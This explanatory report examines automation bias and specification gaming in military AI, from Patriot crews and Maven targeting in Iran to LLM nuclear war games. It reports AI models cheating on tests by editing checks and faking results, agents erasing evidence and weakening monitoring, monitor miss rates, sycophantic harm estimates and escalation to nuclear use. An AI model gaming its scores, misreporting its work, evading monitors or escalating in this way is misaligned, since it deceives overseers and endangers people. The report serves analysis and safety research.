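|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
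| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI followed it most readily, while those who knew least or most were more cautious. This suggests that a short introduction to a new system could make operators more trusting without making them better at judging it.

Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by about 3.5. Together, the factors in the analysis explained only about 2% of the variation in switching.

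Changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible, so switching alone does not show automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn therefore also looked at whether people switched in the right direction. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

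People also deferred to other humans, and they switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively trained. Replacing the software with a trusted expert might therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are reasonable test subjects because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification. But these participants had no military training for the task, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees a track that already has a label. Committing to an answer first may make people more likely to defend it, so the experiment could understate how strongly a label influences a real crew. The experiment is better evidence that prior knowledge affects trust than of how often a trained operator would approve a wrong shot.

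### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Planners were choosing targets to attack rather than defending against missiles, so they could sometimes check a target well before the strike. The military used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the system works. AI models search drone and satellite images and mark possible targets with a yellow box. A person can check the label, compare the aircraft or other weapons available, and order the strike from the same screen. Maven also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to answer questions about the data and look for patterns.

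CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. AI did not necessarily choose all of them. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, working with Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested "hundreds of targets" and ranked them by importance.

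Officials have said clearly that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that people were always in the loop, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. His statements and CSIS's description of the software are good evidence that human approval was part of the process. But Cooper did not say in either statement how long a reviewer spent on each target, what the reviewer could see, or how often anyone rejected a suggestion.

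The pace of the strikes is not enough to work out how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people could have worked in parallel, and they could have approved some targets long before the war. The time available per target depends heavily on the number of reviewers. CSIS cites an assessment of earlier exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had worked 12 hours each to review 1,000 targets, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. This calculation illustrates the effect of staffing and is not an estimate of what happened in Iran.

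CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without reducing their quality. Its evidence is mostly about speed and staff numbers, which cannot show whether reviewers caught more or fewer mistakes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

On the first day of the campaign, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. He also writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Officials told the New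 York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and they blamed people.

The strike is therefore not an established case of automation bias. A human planner working without AI could have made the same mistake by using the outdated map. A careful reviewer could also have missed it, because the target would have matched that map. A recent satellite image might have revealed the mistake, if the reviewer had the time and a reason to look.

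Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, told a newspaper that human approval could become "a mere formality". The Patriot cases make that fear reasonable, but the public evidence from Iran cannot confirm it. Even a record of how often reviewers rejected Maven's suggestions would be hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that the suggestions were good or that nobody was checking them properly. The military could test whether reviewers are checking properly by adding deliberately wrong targets to a training exercise and counting how many they catch, first at an unhurried pace and then at 1,000 targets a day.

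## How an AI could meet its military objective and defeat its purpose

A reviewer can judge only what the software presents, which depends on how its designers chose to score it. If the score leaves out something people care about, the software can score well while making the defence worse.

### When a higher score means a worse defence

Researchers describe the problem with two quantities. Call U the real value of an outcome to the people a system serves, and V the proxy objective, the score that the system maximises. Designers use V because U is usually too complicated to write down. The two often rise together at first, and the damage begins when a further step raises V but lowers U. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this as a signal of over-optimisation:

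V(new behaviour) > V(old behaviour), while U(new behaviour) < U(old behaviour)

Some gaming doesn't produce this signal. A system may exploit a flaw in the score from the start, or raise V while leaving U unchanged. Somebody also has to measure U separately to notice the signal.

In a hypothetical attack, a battery has 20 interceptors, each with an independent 70% chance of destroying its target. Ten missiles are in the air, and ten more will arrive an hour later. The designers programmed the planning software to destroy as many visible missiles as possible. It can see only the first wave, so its objective, V, is the number destroyed in that wave. The commander's objective, U, is the total destroyed in both waves.

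| Interceptors fired at first wave | Destroyed in first wave (V) | Destroyed in second wave | Total destroyed (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 15 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |

V and U both rise as the number of interceptors increases to ten. After that, each extra interceptor targets a missile that another is already targeting, which adds 0.21 to V but loses 0.7 in the second wave. A simple planner that assigned one interceptor to each missile and stopped would protect more than a more sophisticated one that kept searching for a higher score.

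Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several things that compete for limited resources, but the system's score includes only some of them. If the system reaches the best score it can, it pushes everything the score omits down to its lowest possible level. Here the score omits the reserve of interceptors, so the reserve falls to zero.

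They also found conditions under which optimising any incomplete score eventually makes people worse off without limit. These include that the score never changes and that the things it omits can get bad enough. A battery's own losses are limited because the worst it can do is run out of interceptors. People can also do better by revising the score as they go, for example by having the commander reset the objective after the first ten shots.

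An omission can also be harmless. If the chance of a second wave were below 30%, firing all 20 interceptors at the first would be the right choice, and the incomplete score would lead to that choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied another way this can happen, in which V equals U plus an error. Choosing the options with the highest V then tends to favour those whose V is most inflated by error. If the errors follow a bell curve, so that huge ones almost never occur, V slowly becomes less informative but does no harm. If a few errors are enormous, pushing V higher can select options that are worse by U.

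With errors of that second kind, they estimate that even a score with a 0.99 correlation with the real goal is safe only for picking out roughly the top 14% of options. Software that screened 10,000 objects and showed an analyst the best 100 would be picking the top 1%, which would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

### What a wrong engagement costs

A bad score can do harm even when the software has only two choices, to fire or to hold fire. Let p be the probability that a track is an attack. In this invented example, missing an attack costs 100, a wrong engagement costs 50, and a correct decision costs nothing. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 50, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × 100. Firing is therefore better when:

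p × 100 > (1 − p) × 50, which means p > 50 ÷ 150, or one third

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule that the threshold probability for acting is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. It can therefore be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. Here, the best rule is to fire at a track with a 40% chance of being an attack.

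If the designers' score counts a wrong engagement as 1 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If the score counts it as 0, firing at everything scores best. The table applies each score to 1,000 tracks, each with a 10% chance of being an attack.

| Cost of a wrong engagement in the score | Software fires when p exceeds | What it does | Cost according to the score | Real cost |
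|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | Holds fire | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | about 1% | Fires at all 1,000 | 900 | 45,000 |
| 0 | 0% | Fires at all 1,000 | 0 | 45,000 |

With the wrong engagement counted as 1, the software reduces its scored loss by more than nine tenths, but the real loss rises to four and a half times what it was. The software's probability estimates and arithmetic are all correct.

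Engineers can leave out the penalty for firing at friendly aircraft without meaning to. If they train software on recordings of missile attacks that include no friendly aircraft, the software is never penalised for firing at one. A contract that paid only for the share of missiles intercepted could have a similar effect.

Using a single penalty for all wrong engagements is also too crude. Elkan notes that the penalty for an error can differ from case to case. For example, approving a fraudulent credit card purchase costs the bank the amount of the purchase. Shooting down a stray drone by mistake matters far less than shooting down an airliner. If the penalty for shooting down an airliner were 900, the threshold for firing at a track that might be an airliner would be 90%.

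Rewarding plain accuracy can cause the opposite failure. Elkan explains that standard learning methods treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and that one common method often assigns everything to a single class when nearly all its examples belong to that class. If there were one nuclear attack in ten million hours, the invented figure used earlier, a warning program that always reported "no attack" would be right 99.99999% of the time.

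Setting the right penalties for errors helps only if the probability estimates are accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical screening case with the same threshold of one third. An overconfident model estimated a true probability of 40% as about 23%, which is below the threshold, so it would have missed patients it should have caught. Engineers would fix this estimation error by correcting the model, not the score.

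Fixed rules can have the same flaw as a bad score, without any learning. A programmer could write "fire above 1%". The UK government inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, which is a similar flaw. Like a low threshold, broad criteria miss fewer missiles but match more friendly aircraft.

### Recommending what is easy to confirm

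Decision-support software offers more room for gaming because it chooses what to recommend and how to present it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use a scenario to explain the technology in their account of the risks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In the scenario, software merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry comes with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. When one target seems about to move, an analyst asks for new options using weapons already nearby. The software offers a munition with a larger blast, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape.

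The ranking could go wrong if the score rewarded targets that are easy to confirm. Suppose the software earns a point whenever analysts confirm a suggested target, and they can confirm 90% of fuel trucks but only 30% of hidden missile launchers. Suggesting a truck earns 0.9 points on average and suggesting a launcher earns 0.3, so the software ranks trucks first. But if the commander values a launcher ten times as highly as a truck, suggesting a launcher is worth 3 points to the commander and suggesting a truck only 0.9. The software would score well because analysts would confirm nine in ten of its suggestions, but the launchers could still fire.

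Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that sycophancy, in which software gives operators the answer they want, could also distort the estimate of civilian harm. If operators gave better ratings to estimates that let a mission proceed, training on those ratings could lead the software to understate the harm. In their scenario, the commander and the lawyer would then follow the correct procedure using an estimate that was too low.

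A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes a game-playing program that had to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a military version, in which software is rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine. It might do well in exercises but badly against an enemy with irregular tactics, which the exercises did not include.

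This differs from losing skill in a new environment. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The coin program, by contrast, could still get through levels but pursued the wrong goal. The paper adds that fine-tuning a model for one region can make it worse in others, even those in its original training data.

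Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry about software that recommends escalation because it scores well on tactical results and gives too little weight to political ones. All the military examples in their memo are hypothetical, and they do not estimate how often such failures occur in the field.

### How rewards for speed could erode review

A score could also weaken human review even if the software has no aim of escaping control. For example, the software might make 100 recommendations to fire, ten of them wrong, which could be displayed in two ways.

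The full display includes sensor readings that conflict with the recommendation. Operators using it take 40 seconds per case and reject eight of the wrong recommendations and two of the good ones. The short display gives only a label and a confidence figure. Operators using it take 10 seconds per case and reject two of the wrong recommendations and one of the good ones.

The short display is four times as fast and raises the acceptance rate from 90% to 97%, but it also raises the number of wrong engagements from two to eight. If we apply the penalties from the earlier example and count each rejected good recommendation as a missed attack, the total penalty for mistakes rises from 300 to 500.

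If designers rewarded either speed or acceptance, training would favour the short display. This could happen even if the software had no plan to avoid oversight and no representation of the operator. A company that tested two screen layouts and kept the one with faster approvals would also choose the short display. Operators' automation bias would make the problem harder to notice, because they would be comfortable with the display that showed them less.

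Training on human approval can go wrong, as it did in an experiment that CNAS describes. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. The people reviewed every attempt but couldn't see well enough to tell the difference.

The Pentagon has strong reasons to reward speed. Its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by CNAS, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This doesn't show that any fielded system trains on approval times, but a contractor who offered faster approvals would be offering what the Pentagon wants. Somebody would therefore have to measure how many mistakes reviewers still caught.

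### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a military AI gaming its objective describes an event that never happened. At a conference in Britain in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, he said that a drone was assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. In his account, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. After it was trained not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

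The story spread widely online. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, published a correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run it. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reports that an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had conducted any such simulation.

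The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it has some value as an illustration. The imagined score gave points for destroying missile sites and took none away for killing the operator. The fix penalised killing the operator but not destroying the tower, so a system that searched for the highest score would find the next omission.

The story also assumes that the drone may fire unless the operator refuses. If it needed the operator's approval, killing the operator would end its chances of earning more points. The system therefore has a human on the loop, despite Hamilton's description of a human giving the final instruction. Designers could remove the incentive to kill the operator by requiring approval before the drone fires. Training could still favour whatever made the operator approve more often, as with the short display.

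### CNAS on misaligned military AI

*Off Target*, a March 2026 CNAS paper, argues that armed forces should treat misalignment as a separate problem from unreliability. It regards the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as failures of reliability. Such accidents led to decades of investment in testing, which CNAS thinks has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can follow the software's rules. They cannot do that with a large neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI.

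CNAS argues that greater skill usually helps an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one worse. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things would get better at finding them. A misaligned system may also do well in tests, because the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour there, as they did while the coin was on the right. It can also make many small choices that all push towards the same wrong result, whereas an unreliable system's mistakes may push in different directions and get corrected.

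The danger may be greater in military use, according to CNAS. War produces unfamiliar situations, and enemies create them deliberately. AI companies also train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work can call for secrecy, deception and force. A model would have to learn when these are authorised without carrying them into other work. More speculatively, CNAS warns that the many stories in training data about military AIs turning on their operators could influence how models behave.

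*Off Target* acknowledges that researchers have seen worse misbehaviour in experiments than in real use, and that critics have reasonably called some of the experiments unrealistic. Cheating on tests is nevertheless common among current models, as CNAS (2026) noted in July. The paper considers the risk greatest for models that can carry out cyber operations or help develop other AI systems, because mistakes there could be irreversible. It does not put missile defence in that group.

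Most of its evidence also comes from large language models, not from the programs that classify radar tracks. That makes it more relevant to intelligence and planning, where Maven already uses such models, than to a Patriot's fire control.

CNAS wants agencies to run exercises in which experts play a misaligned model, with the same access the model would have, and look for ways to cause harm that the safeguards would miss. It also recommends buying models from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. As with two warning sensors, this helps only if the models don't share the same fault.

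CNAS notes that organisations today generally restrict what AI systems can see and do. For instance, a planning system can't carry out its own plans. CNAS expects pressure to relax these limits, because a more capable system becomes more useful when it has more data and authority.

### The case for narrow systems

Others see such limits as the best reason not to expect much gaming. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue that the more clearly designers define a tool's task, the easier it is to make sure the tool works and the less likely people are to use it for something untested. One example is software that works out which areas a sniper could see from a given point. The researchers also trust predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, more than forecasts of what an enemy will decide.

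Probasco and colleagues have more doubts about language models that companies advertise as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. They want commanders to use language models only for tasks that somebody has tested. Much of the software in missile defence is narrower, and a program that can only label a track as one of six types cannot flatter an operator or hide a document.

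Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer some theoretical support in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. In their mathematical model, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence in pursuing a flawed objective. Limiting the modelled system's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces useful results. They add that systems more capable than people would be much harder to make safe, because a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what people want.

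The argument transfers only partly to weapons. Its example is software that writes code for an electricity grid, where random actions would probably cause minor problems because even getting a change accepted takes skill. Software already authorised to fire a loaded launcher could kill people without such skill. In the fire-or-hold example, there are only two possible actions, and a wrong penalty in the score was enough to make the software choose the harmful one 1,000 times.

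Making a system narrow therefore rules out the more inventive kinds of gaming, such as the robotic arm's trick with the camera, but it does not correct a bad score. The main advantage is that engineers can find the flaw more easily. They could run recordings of friendly aircraft through the fire-or-hold software and see at once that it fired at all of them. A similar test of a general-purpose planner would have to cover far more situations and far more possible responses to each.

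Even narrow software cannot be fully tested with recorded data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such tests can miss what happens when an algorithm changes the environment in which it works, even if the algorithm doesn't use machine learning. An enemy who has seen how a battery responds may attack differently the next time, so software that scored well against recorded attacks may do badly against later ones.

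The case for narrow systems also assumes that the military follows its own rules for building and testing them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that weapons and other AI projects did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's guidelines. The watchdog's survey included weapons that use AI to recognise targets, the sort of narrow task that testing should make safe.

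## What tests of current AI models show

Military examples of specification gaming are still hypothetical, but researchers have measured it in AI models that write software. Other researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. These simulations show which actions a model picks under the rules of the game, but they do not measure specification gaming.

### Cheating for a higher score

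METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In one test, METR, which evaluates advanced AI, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a calculation. A scorer timed the program and compared its output with a known answer. o3's program found the answer the scorer had worked out and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

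How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs across one broad set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a second set, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR eventually found cheating in every run of one task in the second set. The model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, which may have made cheating easier and more obvious, and those tasks may also have been harder.

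The boat in Coast Runners had no information about its designers' wish for it to finish the race. METR argues that o3 is different because it can describe what its users want. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan to take the scorer's answer fitted the user's intention, the answer was "no" all ten times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this, and it still cheated in most runs. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as scientific research with real consequences, though with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 88%. METR adds that o3 may have been able to recognise that the scenario was contrived.

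People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller study that adapted tests from METR and another group, found that o3 cheated by far the most of the models tested, often after being told not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

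### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to judge run by run what counted as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed most of that judgement by altering the automatic tests for coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the program treats 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models that the instructions took priority, so a model could pass the altered tests only by disobeying the instructions.

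OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on large software projects when the researchers had changed one expected answer in the tests. On short, self-contained problems altered in the same way, it passed only 2.9%. When the tests contradicted each other as well as the instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software-project tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

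These tasks have no honest solution, so the rates measure how often models cheat when they can't succeed honestly, not how often they cheat in ordinary work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models from November, found a similar pattern on ordinary problems. On easy problems, models rarely tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, but more of them tried on harder problems. Some models recognised that they were in a test environment and cheated anyway.

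Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating. The table gives results for the version with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions to stop and report a faulty test | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions to stop and report a faulty test | o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% |
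| Stricter instructions to stop and report a faulty test | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| An option to flag the task for a person and quit | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| An option to flag the task for a person and quit | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

Stricter wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but helped much less on realistic ones. Giving the model the option to quit worked better than stricter wording on the realistic problems, perhaps because it offered an acceptable way to fail, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on tasks they could have solved honestly. Letting a model keep resubmitting after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

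Another AI model that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on software projects. If GPT-5 cheated on 54 out of 100 software projects, a monitor that caught 65% of the cheating would miss about 19 cases.

METR warns against simply penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because that also rewards cheating the monitor can't see. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring and then fixing it.

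### Newer models

Cheating has declined in some newer models but has not disappeared. AI companies publish test results in documents called system cards. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

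On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same warning lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24%). Testing the warning on only one of these models would have misled a developer about the other.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. One reason is that models sometimes reason about how they will be graded, so they may behave differently in a test. To make cheating easier to measure, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

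Teaching a model good values may not stop it from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it "character training", which teaches a model rules or values, and then trained it on coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model still learned to cheat. Larger models might respond differently, but any organisation, including a military contractor, could face the same problem if it takes a commercial model and trains it further to maximise a score the organisation has chosen.

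In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks might also start to misbehave elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

Some of the most serious cases in 2026 involved agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an unreleased OpenAI model in METR's tests ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase the evidence. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though its instructions had ruled that out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Futurism reports that METR's researchers were not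 yet alarmed, partly because they doubted that the models could hide such activity on a large scale. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring.

### From coding agents to weapons

None of these rates applies to fire-control software, because a program that labels a radar track as a missile or an aircraft can't read files, edit tests or try hundreds of approaches as a coding agent can. We therefore can't use GPT-5's 76% rate to estimate the chance that a Patriot battery will fire at the wrong object.

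The results suggest that a general-purpose model may understand what its users want and still pursue the score, even when told plainly not to. METR also points out that the models earned no reward for their scores in its tests. They had apparently learned to cheat during training and kept doing it in the tests. A model could therefore cheat in military use, even if its users never show it a score.

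The same general-purpose models are already in military use. Maven, the American targeting system, reportedly worked with Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran. Suppose a commander asks such a system for 50 targets that meet certain criteria, but only 30 exist. The system could report the shortfall, or it could interpret the criteria loosely until it had 50. The request resembles a coding task that can be passed only by cheating. The experiments suggest that commanders should accept a shortfall as an answer and check that the system reports one when it exists.

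METR considered the cheating it saw fairly harmless because the resulting code usually failed in ways that anyone could notice. Cheating would be harder to notice in a target list, where 20 doubtful targets out of 50 would look much like the other 30.

Coding models could also affect fire control indirectly, by writing its software. If a contractor's coding agent could see the recorded radar tracks used in an acceptance test, it might write a program that recognised those recordings and handled other tracks badly. Independent testers could catch this by using recordings the agent had never seen.

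How often any of this happens in military use is unknown. Finding out would require testing systems with the instructions, data and permissions they have when deployed.

### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

The war-game experiments concern a different danger, that a model might recommend or choose to escalate a conflict. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early set, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight imaginary countries, all played by the same language model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three starting situations.

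GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1–0.2% of their actions, depending on the situation. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so in the situation with no initial conflict, the countries GPT-3.5 controlled still launched an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions.

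Rivera and colleagues also saw sudden jumps in escalation that they could not predict. They presented the work as a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer confrontations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

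Payne counted how often each model crossed three thresholds.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the first threshold in 95% of the games. "Nuclear use was near-universal," Payne wrote in a blog post quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But choosing any option higher on the scale also counts as crossing the first threshold, and some of those options are threats, so the 95% may include games in which a side threatened a huge attack without firing a nuclear weapon.

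The figures for full nuclear war include accidents, because Payne's rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

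Deadlines seem to have greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75%. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much more restrained. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

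### Why the models escalated

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model trying to win therefore had a good reason to escalate.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a similar crisis without giving the players goals or a menu of moves. At first, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

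League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They suspect that the objective caused the change but say they cannot confirm this from their runs. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. More runs would not remove a bias built into the model, because that bias would affect every run in the same way.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This explanation and League and Dawson's could both be right, since a model might learn threats from its training data and use them when its objective requires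 winning.

### Asking for advice instead of a move

In a much larger experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. The models had no opponent to beat or territory to win. The researchers varied the countries and wording and ran each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The escalation questions offered five options: do nothing to escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

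Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, appearing in 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

Payne's 95% and this 2% differ partly because Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If two players each made 16 independent choices, with a 2% chance of nuclear use each time, about 48% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as differences in the rules or the models, or Payne's inclusion of threats above the first threshold.

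The advice also depended on which country was asking. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may not be bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. When the prompt included sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. These sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

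The language of a prompt may also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of an imaginary conflict and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

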